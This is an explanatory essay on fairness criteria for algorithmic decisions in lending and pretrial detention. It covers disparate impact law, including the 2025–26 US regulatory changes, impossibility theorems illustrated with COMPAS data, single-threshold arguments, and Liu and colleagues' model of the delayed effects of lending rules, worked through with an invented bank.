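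Hedden limits what he claims from this example. Its groups are rooms rather than races, and the people in room B have not been oppressed. He needs only one fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not require it, and he allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes predictions from decisions, because a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. He mentions different risk thresholds for different groups as one possible remedy.

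Much of Hellman's position is therefore compatible with Hedden's argument, because she too treats disparities as evidence of unfairness. The two differ mainly over calibration, which Hedden finds plausible as a requirement of fairness and Hellman treats as a matter of what to believe.

Other philosophers have tried to defend the stronger claim. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that predictions based on how similar people behaved, such as a credit score that applies other borrowers' records to a new applicant, may have to meet fairness conditions that do not apply to predictions based on facts about one individual, such as a coin's label. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) instead modifies equalized odds and predictive parity so that both can be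 satisfied at the same time. Predictive parity requires that selected people succeed equally often in each group.

A defender of parity could also point out that the people in Hedden's example are assigned to rooms at random, so everyone starts with the same chance of ending up in either room, whereas people are not randomly assigned a race after receiving their credit histories. This difference explains why the coin case seems harmless, but it does not show that equal rates are the right remedy when the assignment is not random. Hedden's example shows that unequal rates are not always unfair. It does not refute arguments based on biased records, past injustice or a lender's failure to collect better data, but each of those arguments needs evidence about the particular case.

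### Equal rates and American law

American discrimination law also uses unequal rates to start an inquiry. It distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main statute on employment discrimination, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less discriminatory effect.

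The four-fifths guideline applies at the first step. Federal agencies wrote in 1978 that they would generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of applicants from group B, the guideline flags a rate below 48% for group A. A rate of 50% would pass, although it violates demographic parity. The equal opportunity rule in the lending example would also pass, because its selection rates of 40% and 47.7% have a ratio of 0.84.

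Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the guideline is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, though computer scientists often treat it as the legal definition. The paper also points out that the guideline flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones. A firm that hires three of four men and two of four women fails the test, but would pass if it hired one more woman. A firm that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes, although a gap that large in so many applicants is very unlikely to be due to chance.

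Setting group-specific thresholds is technically the simplest way to equalise rates but one of the riskiest legally, because an employer that does so to correct a disparity may itself be discriminating unlawfully. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

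Hellman argues that the law allows algorithms to use race more than many engineers assume. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants, and a model given each defendant's race could use housing only where it was informative. She argues that using race this way is not always disparate treatment. Her argument supports making scores more accurate, but it does not establish that a lender may set a lower cut-off for one race. She also wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

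### The retreat from disparate impact since 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order could not repeal statutes, so Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provision. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows disparate-impact claims.

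Credit in general was more exposed because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is worded less explicitly. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had contained the "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the CFPB reads this phrase as not referring to an action's effects. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

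The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design credit for disadvantaged groups. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. Under the CFPB's reading of the Act, a lender is still liable for treating races differently but not for unequal approval rates alone. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 cut the data that small-business lenders must report, including prices and reasons for denial, which makes outside checks harder.

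Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026. They mainly claim that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the agency did not follow the required procedures (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees standing as a possible obstacle, because the plaintiffs must show that the rule directly interferes with their core activities. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers, represented by the National Consumer Law Center, filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer for the National Consumer Law Center, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026; Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending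 Rules*). The central question in both cases is what the Act means, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

Some states have moved the other way. California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. This is a litigant's claim, not a court's finding, but any lender that tries to remove a disparity with separate cut-offs does face this conflict. A lender can avoid it if it can find a neutral rule that predicts as well and excludes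 fewer people.

European Union law also requires justification but does not set a rate. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Member states may adopt measures to compensate for such disadvantages. But in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice limited the use of group membership in pricing when it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics.

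## The case for one risk threshold for everyone

Legal limits on group-specific thresholds fit the idea that people who pose the same risk should get the same decision, which some statisticians defend as fair on other grounds. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied this idea to judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They proved that when risk estimates are accurate, a single threshold best serves the decision-maker's stated aim, and that parity criteria generally require different thresholds for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, used this result in a broader argument against parity criteria.

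### Why one cut-off does best

Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true success probability p. Let c be its break-even point and d the chance that its rule selects that applicant, which is 1 or 0 unless the rule uses a lottery. The bank's average gain per applicant is then proportional to:

average of d × (p − c)

For the invented bank, c is 0.8.

Each applicant contributes d × (p − c) to the average. This contribution is largest with d = 1 when p is above c, and with d = 0 when p is below c. A rule that selects everyone above c and nobody below it makes every contribution as large as possible, so no other rule can have a higher average. Since c depends only on the bank's gains and losses, it is the same for every group.

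A fairness constraint limits which rules the bank can use, so it cannot raise the maximum. If the single cut-off violates the constraint, the maximum falls unless the bank can comply by changing only its decisions about people exactly at c.

The result also holds when places are limited. If a rule selects someone with a 0.6 chance of success and rejects someone with a 0.7 chance, swapping them raises the expected number of successes. The best rule therefore fills the places in order of people's chance of success, starting with the highest.

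In the pretrial case, p is the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. If preventing one crime does as much good as two detentions do harm, c is 1/2, and the court should detain everyone whose risk is above 50%.

### Why its defenders think it fair

Corbett-Davies and Goel connect the single cut-off to what the economist Gary Becker called taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group. If a bank breaks even on loans with a 0.8 chance of repayment but requires a 0.9 chance from members of group A, it discriminates in this sense because it refuses them profitable loans. The bank avoids this by applying its break-even point to everyone.

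They also argue that the harms and benefits of a decision often fall within one community. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, for example, and a borrower who defaults pays the fees. If the cut-off reflects these harms and benefits correctly, the best cut-off overall is also the best for each community. This second argument does not necessarily apply to the invented bank, because its break-even point leaves out the borrower's losses.

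The theorem also assumes that a mistake does equal harm whoever it affects, and that one decision does not change the value of another. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that these assumptions sometimes fail. For example, a university may want a varied class, so the value of admitting one student depends on who else gets in.

A single risk cut-off also requires a score that reflects the same risk for every group. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. If a court applied one cut-off to this score, it would detain some women who pose less risk than men it releases. Corbett-Davies and Goel propose using a score that takes sex into account, as Wisconsin's does.

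A decision-maker can discriminate with a calibrated score by leaving out information. Suppose the invented bank gave every member of A the group's average score of 0.525. The score would still be calibrated and the cut-off would be 0.8 for everyone, but the bank would refuse all of A, including the 10 in every 100 who have a 0.9 chance of repaying. This resembles redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood to refuse creditworthy members of minorities. An outsider who sees only scores and outcomes cannot detect this discrimination, so a single cut-off is harder to audit than it looks.

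### Unequal error rates under identical treatment

A bank applies the same standard to two groups if the least promising person it selects from each group has the same chance of repaying a loan. Selection rates and error rates do not measure this. They are averages that include people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how many people in each group are at each level of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

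The distribution of scores within each group also affects the success rate among selected people. Suppose the invented bank's break-even point fell to 0.7, so that it lent to the top two score bands in both groups. Then 82.5% of A's borrowers and 86.3% of B's would repay. B's rate would be higher because three quarters of its borrowers are in the top band, compared with half of A's.

Becker's "outcome test" for discrimination compares these success rates, on the theory that people held to a higher standard do better once selected. Here it would wrongly indicate that the bank is stricter with B. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls the outcome test one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied the test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that it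 can mislead in practice.

Error rates in Broward County show the same pattern. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending for 3,377 defendants without using race. A single cut-off that detained 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Black defendants were more likely to be above the cut-off, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

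In criminal justice, a "positive" is usually a prediction that someone will reoffend. For defendants, "false positive" in the rest of this section therefore means someone who is predicted to reoffend but does not.

Hardt and colleagues argued that equalising error rates encourages decision-makers to collect better data on groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of bad prediction. They measured predictive quality by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which would be 50% for guessing. That chance was 76% among black defendants and 75% among white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

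They then equalised the false positive rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse, grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving everyone in a group its average score. The rates matched only when predictive quality had fallen to 57%, so the black defendants above the cut-off were mostly there by chance. A court that cared about public safety would have no reason to do this, but an auditor who checked only false positive rates would see an improvement.

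### Criteria that cannot all hold

The conflict is not limited to rules with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered any method of assigning probability scores and set three conditions:

- Within each group, the scores are calibrated as literal probabilities.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
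- People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let b be a group's base rate, s the average score of its members who succeed, and f the average score of those who fail. The group's average score is b × s + (1 − b) × f. Under the first condition it also equals b, so:

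b × (1 − s) = (1 − b) × f

If s and f are the same in both groups but b differs, both groups can satisfy this equation only when s = 1 and f = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The invented score meets the first condition, but the base rates differ (52.5% in A and 79% in B), so at least one of the other two conditions must fail, and here both do. People who would repay have an average score of 0.58 in A and 0.82 in B, and people who would default average 0.46 in A and 0.66 in B.

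Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but do not ensure that a useful score meets them. Giving everyone the same score would then meet them, but the decision-maker would learn nothing about individuals from it.

### The arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute

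Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions, using the best-known dispute in the field. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County and checked who reoffended within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these figures, counting scores of 5 to 10 as high risk:

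| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Precision (share of high-risk people who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

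ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the label's precision was similar for both groups, so it meant about the same thing for each.

Chouldechova showed that these figures are linked. Let b be the base rate of reoffending, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the precision. As a share of the whole group, true positives make up b × (1 − FNR). For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − b, gives:

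FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For black defendants this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23.

Suppose COMPAS had its overall precision of 61% and its overall false negative rate of 37% for both groups. The false positive rates would still differ, at 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so 16 points of the 21-point gap would remain. If instead both groups had the overall false positive and false negative rates, precision would be 67% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Judges would then have a reason to take the same label more seriously when the defendant was black.

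*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset that raised the recorded rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova's equation holds whatever the correct figures are.

The equation does not determine which criterion to give up. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the results look very different from the perspective of defendants, especially those wrongly labelled as future criminals. Chouldechova's analysis supports taking that perspective seriously. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra punishment for people who would not reoffend is proportional to their group's false positive rate. If the label added 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about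 two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think false positive rates are a poor measure even of this kind of burden. Suppose the police began arresting black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them all as low risk. If this added 1,000 people who did not reoffend to ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%. Nobody labelled high risk would be better off, and 1,000 more people would have been arrested.

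### What parity costs in profit and safety

In the lending example, the bank's profit per applicant falls from 0.255 units to 0.164 under equal opportunity and to 0.143 under demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for a model lender, using the 2003 credit-score data.

| Rule | Invented bank, profit per applicant | Invented bank, share of maximum | 2003 data, share of maximum |
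|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.255 | 100% | 100% |
| One score cut-off for everyone | 0.255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.164 | 64% | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 0.154 | 60% | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 0.143 | 56% | 69.8% |

The first two rules differ in the 2003 data because the score is only roughly calibrated. The most profitable rule lends to people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and that chance corresponds to a slightly different score in each racial group. A single risk cut-off can therefore require different score cut-offs for different groups. The percentages don't measure a bank's actual profits, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, not just on the new loan.

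Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated how much more violent crime would result in Broward County from departing from a single risk threshold. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, so detaining a lower-risk person meant releasing a higher-risk one.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom a single cut-off would release |
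|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalising false positive rates can harm both groups. They suppose the right cut-off is a 25% risk of violent crime, which means society would detain four people to prevent one such crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to detain white defendants above 17% and black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these figures in the opposite order, but only this order fits its explanation that the rule is too strict with white defendants.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% are jailed unnecessarily. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% go free, and if they reoffend, their victims are likely to come from their own communities.

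The argument depends on the 25% figure including all the harm and expense of detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that someone who thinks jailing a black defendant does more social damage than jailing a white one could justify different cut-offs within the same framework.

### How large the cost is in practice

The theorem shows that parity cannot raise the decision-maker's gain when scores are accurate, but it does not say how much parity costs. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four settings where an organisation could help only a limited number of people:

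- mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
- support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding targets, a scenario the researchers built from public data

They set group-specific thresholds that equalised true positive rates, here the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. They chose the thresholds using one period's data and tested them on a later period. In Kansas, the share reached by the unadjusted models had been 40% to 100% higher among white people in need than among black people in need. The new thresholds made the two shares nearly equal. In all four settings, precision changed by less than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

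These results are compatible with the theorem. A small shift in a cut-off changes decisions only for people near it, and choosing one of them over another makes little difference to the decision-maker. If people are spread evenly around the cut-off, doubling the shift roughly quadruples the decision-maker's loss. Small corrections can therefore cause almost no loss even where large ones cause a substantial loss.

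Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity kept the necessary shifts small. When a programme can help very few people, its cut-off is high, and many people just below it also need help. El Salvador's education ministry could support about 10,000 of 300,000 students, whereas the Broward County rules detained 30% of defendants and the invented bank lends to 51% of applicants. But precision in Kansas was unaffected at every programme size the researchers tried, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation. The researchers expect a greater loss of precision where predictions are much less accurate for one group than for another.

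*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tested several fairness criteria on four standard datasets, including COMPAS. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under small to moderate fairness penalties and fell visibly under strong ones. Researchers still judge new methods by the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For example, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) plots accuracy against the demographic parity gap, and several of the methods it compares let a user choose a point on the curve without retraining the model.

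On the other side, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), which concerns property tax assessments, cites projects that improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. These results are consistent with the theorem, which takes the score as given, because better data change the score. Both camps want better data. Hardt and colleagues expect the loss from requiring equal opportunity to shrink as prediction improves. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to the single-threshold standard.

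Biased labels may explain some of the measured losses. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a rule that corrects for this will look less accurate when researchers check it against arrests. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used violent offences partly for this reason, since the racial mix of people arrested for them is in line with victims' reports.

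### Consequences beyond the first decision

Whether a single cut-off is best depends on the decision-maker's aim. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a longer paper that reuses the 2018 title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. Admitting the applicants most likely to graduate may not be its best policy. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that common parity criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse on both counts than another the college could have chosen. They recommend choosing policies by their consequences rather than requiring either parity or a single cut-off.

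The 2017 theorem leaves out long-term effects, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the quantity it maximises "immediate utility". They suggest that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually produce a more productive distribution of wealth. Like the parity criteria, the single cut-off uses risk estimates from one population at one moment. If loans change how many people can repay next year, or if applicants respond to the rule, today's most profitable rule may not stay the most profitable.

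## The case for judging a rule by what happens to people afterwards

Liu and colleagues propose judging a bank's lending rule by its later effects on borrowers. They ask how each group's average credit score changes after borrowers repay or default, focusing mainly on the disadvantaged group.

In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) argue on ethical grounds that equal selection rates matter only if they help to change the conditions that made the rates unequal. They discuss the quotas that several European countries have set for women on company boards, typically 30% to 40%. If companies met a quota by preferring women at every appointment, but the pool of candidates they considered qualified never changed, Schwöbel and Remmers would not count that as success, because in their view a good intervention eventually makes itself unnecessary.

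Judging a rule by its consequences does not automatically favour the most accurate or most profitable one. A bank that lends only to wealthy people will make few mistakes, since they can repay out of other income if an investment fails. But people from poorer families then never borrow for a business, and the difference in wealth persists.

### One round of lending

The model of Liu and colleagues covers a single round. The bank chooses a rule and lends, the borrowers repay or default, and their scores change. The scores of refused applicants stay the same. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. For a borrower with success probability p, the expected change is:

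75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is zero at p = 2/3, the borrower's own break-even point. The table shows the formula's values for the four score bands of the invented population.

| Success probability | Expected change in the borrower's score | Bank's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.50 |
| 0.75 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −15 | −1.00 |
| 0.4 | −60 | −2.00 |

On average, a loan in the top band benefits both the bank and the borrower, and a loan in either of the bottom two bands hurts both. A loan in the second-highest band helps the borrower but loses the bank money, because the bank's loss from a default is larger, relative to its gain from repayment, than the borrower's. Anyone who loses k times as much from failure as they gain from success breaks even at a success probability of k/(k + 1). The bank loses four times as much as it gains, so it breaks even at 0.8,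 while the borrower loses twice as much and breaks even at 0.667. In group A, 10 in every 100 members have a repayment probability between those two values, compared with 20 in every 100 in group B, and the unconstrained bank refuses them all.

A group's average change is the sum, across all bands, of the product of three numbers: the share of the group in the band, the chance that the bank selects someone in that band, and the expected change. The unconstrained bank lends only to the top band, which holds 10% of A, so A's average rises by 0.10 × 52.5 = 5.25 points. Out of every 100 members of A, nine gain 75 points, one loses 150, and the other 90 stay where they were.

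### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plot a group's average change against its selection rate, and call the graph the outcome curve. The bank lends to the highest scorers first, so moving right along the graph means lowering the cut-off. For group A, the curve has four straight pieces:

| Selection rate in A | Success probability of the marginal applicant | Effect of one more percentage point | Average change at the end of the piece |
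|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.9 | +0.525 | +5.25 |
| 10–20% | 0.75 | +0.1875 | +7.125 |
| 20–40% | 0.6 | −0.15 | +4.125 |
| 40–100% | 0.4 | −0.6 | −31.875 |

The curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. The slope at any point is the expected change for the marginal applicant, and each new borrower has a lower score, and therefore a lower expected change, than the one before. The curve peaks at a selection rate of 20%, where the marginal applicant's success probability falls past 2/3.

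This shape depends on the assumption that people with higher scores benefit more from a loan. If people with low scores benefited most, perhaps because they had no other source of credit, extra lending could start to help again after it had begun to do harm.

The unconstrained rate of 10% serves as the point of comparison and divides the curve into four regions:

- Below 10%, A does worse than under the unconstrained rule. This is relative harm from too little lending.
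- Between 10% and 32.5%, A does better than under the unconstrained rule.
- Between 32.5% and 46.9%, A's average still rises, but by less than under the unconstrained rule. This is relative harm from too much lending.
- Above 46.9%, A's average falls, which is active harm.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any given number of loans, a cut-off is the best rule for both the group and the bank. If the bank lent to 10% of A at random, most of the loans would go to people likely to default, and A's average score would fall by 3.2 points instead of rising by 5.25 under a cut-off.

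### The fairness criteria on the curve

The selection rates worked out earlier for each rule can now be placed on the curve.

| Rule | A's selection rate | Repay, per 100 members of A | Default, per 100 members of A | A's average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10% | 9 | 1 | +5.25 |
| Best rate for A | 20% | 16.5 | 3.5 | +7.125 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 28.5 | 11.5 | +4.125 |
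| Demographic parity | 60% | 36.5 | 23.5 | −7.875 |

Demographic parity causes active harm. It quadruples the number of borrowers in A who repay but multiplies the number who default by more than 23, and each default takes away twice as many points as a repayment adds. Equal opportunity causes relative harm because it raises A's average by less than the unconstrained rule does. Both criteria extend lending past the second band, where loans help, into bands where the typical borrower loses points.

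At the best rate for A, the bank loses a little on each loan in the second band. Neither criterion leads the bank to choose that rate, because neither accounts for how loans affect borrowers. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for that rate directly, within a limit on lost profit.

### When the criteria help and when they harm

The results so far come from one set of invented numbers, and Liu and colleagues worked out how far they generalise. They first showed that the unconstrained rule never causes active harm if every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this rule the bank makes only profitable loans, so each loan has a positive expected effect on the borrower, and the total expected effect is also positive.

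The condition holds whenever the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. Liu and colleagues think this is usual, because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but can gain only the interest. However, a lender with high fees or valuable collateral might lose only half a unit on a default for every unit it earned on a repaid loan. It would then break even at a success probability of 1/3 and lend to everyone in the invented population. A's average would fall by almost 32 points, even without a fairness constraint.

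The fairness criteria come with no such guarantee. Either one can raise the group's average, leave it unchanged or lower it, and which of these happens can depend on the size of the group. The next table changes only A's share of the population in the lending example.

| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: A's selection rate and average change | Equal opportunity: A's selection rate and average change |
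|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60%, −7.9 | 58.5%, −7.0 |
| 18% | 60%, −7.9 | 40%, +4.1 |
| 25% | 40%, +4.1 | 40%, +4.1 |
| 50% | 20%, +7.1 | 20%, +7.1 |
| 75% | 10%, +5.3 | 10%, +5.3 |

A bank can close a gap between groups A and B by lending more to A or less to B. When A is small, bad loans to A cost the bank little in total, while turning away good customers in B costs it a lot, so it over-lends to A. When A is half the population, the bank splits the adjustment between the groups and happens to reach the lending rate that is best for A. When A is three quarters of the population, the bank doesn't change its lending to A and cuts lending to B. A rule intended to protect minorities therefore puts the smallest ones at the greatest risk.

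Liu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Demographic parity causes active harm if A is a small enough share of the population and if lending to A at B's unconstrained rate would lower A's average. In the example, B's unconstrained rate is 60%, and the harm occurs when A's share is below 20%. Equal opportunity can also cause active harm when A's share is small enough, which in the example means below about 14%. Both criteria improve on the unconstrained rule for some intermediate range of group sizes if the bank starts out lending too little to A.

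Between 14% and 20%, equal opportunity raises A's average and demographic parity lowers it. Liu and colleagues show that such a range exists whenever three conditions hold: A's score distribution has the same shape as the other group's but is shifted downwards, the probability of success rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would not lower that average. But they also found cases where demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms, so neither criterion is always safer.

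Equal opportunity can also harm the disadvantaged group by reducing its loans. Suppose that 30 of every 100 members of A have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 0.1 chance. In B, 50 have a 0.9 chance and 50 have a 0.7 chance. The unconstrained bank lends only to the top band in each group, which is 30% of A and 50% of B. A's true positive rate is 79%, compared with 56% in B, because most of the people in A who would repay are in its top band. To equalise these rates, the bank has to lend less to A or more to B. If A is again 18% of the population, it is cheaper to cut A's selection rate from 30% to 21%, which lowers A's average gain from 15.75 points to 11.2.

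When inequality within the disadvantaged group, A, is high, a fairness criterion can reduce the share of A that the bank selects. Demographic parity cannot do this if the unconstrained bank selects a smaller share of A than of B, because equalising the two rates does not lower the smaller one.

### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 credit-score data for Black and non-Hispanic white Americans. They took the score distribution and the repayment rate at each score from the data, and used national population figures to set the groups' shares at 18% and 82%. They modeled two kinds of bank, one that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan and one that loses ten times as much.

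| Loss on a default, relative to the gain on a repaid loan | Bank's break-even point | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | No active harm | No active harm | Active harm to Black borrowers |
| 10 | 0.91 | No active harm | No active harm | No active harm |

At a ratio of 4, equal opportunity and the unconstrained rule had similar effects on the average score of Black borrowers. Demographic parity lowered it.

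The stricter bank, which has the higher ratio, turns away many people whom a loan would help: those whose chance of repaying is between the borrower's break-even point of 0.67 and the bank's of 0.91. Extra lending therefore reaches people who benefit before people who lose. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness criteria may do more good in such settings, where the bank's interests differ more from the borrowers'.

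But a criterion can cause no active harm and still not help. If the ratio in the invented population were 8, the bank would meet demographic parity by cutting its lending rate for B from 60% to 10% and leaving A's at 10%, so nobody in A would be better off.

The simulation uses real scores and repayment records, but Liu and colleagues chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points themselves, so it does not show what happened to real borrowers. They also counted trouble on any account as a default, not just on the new loan, so the simulation probably overstates how soon extra lending starts to do harm. The assumed population shares matter too. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reran the model with the two groups' shares in the credit data, 12% and 88%. With a smaller Black share, demographic parity would if anything lead the bank to over-lend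 more.

### If a refusal also does harm

Liu and colleagues treat a refusal as harmless in their model. They acknowledge that a rejected application can lower a credit score slightly, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. The only damage from refusals in the model is a wider gap between A and B. The unconstrained rule raises A's average by 5.25 points and B's by 31.5, so A falls further behind even though its average rises.

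This measure leaves out most of what defenders of equal rates think a refusal costs. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, likewise point out that being refused a loan could cause further financial problems. Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points for each refusal. The same deduction in the invented population changes the ranking of the rules:

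| Rule | A's average change if a refusal costs nothing | A's average change if a refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | +5.25 | −39.75 |
| Equal opportunity | +4.125 | −25.875 |
| Demographic parity | −7.875 | −27.875 |

Every rule now causes active harm, so the guarantee that an unconstrained bank never does so no longer holds. The unconstrained rule is the worst because it refuses 90% of the group.

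A harm much smaller than 50 points would change the ranking. Equal opportunity is better for A than the unconstrained rule if a refusal does more than 3.75 points of harm, and demographic parity is better if it does more than 26.25. For credit scores alone, Liu and colleagues are probably right that the effect is small. For wellbeing more broadly, nobody can say which rule is best for A without an estimate of how much harm a refusal does.

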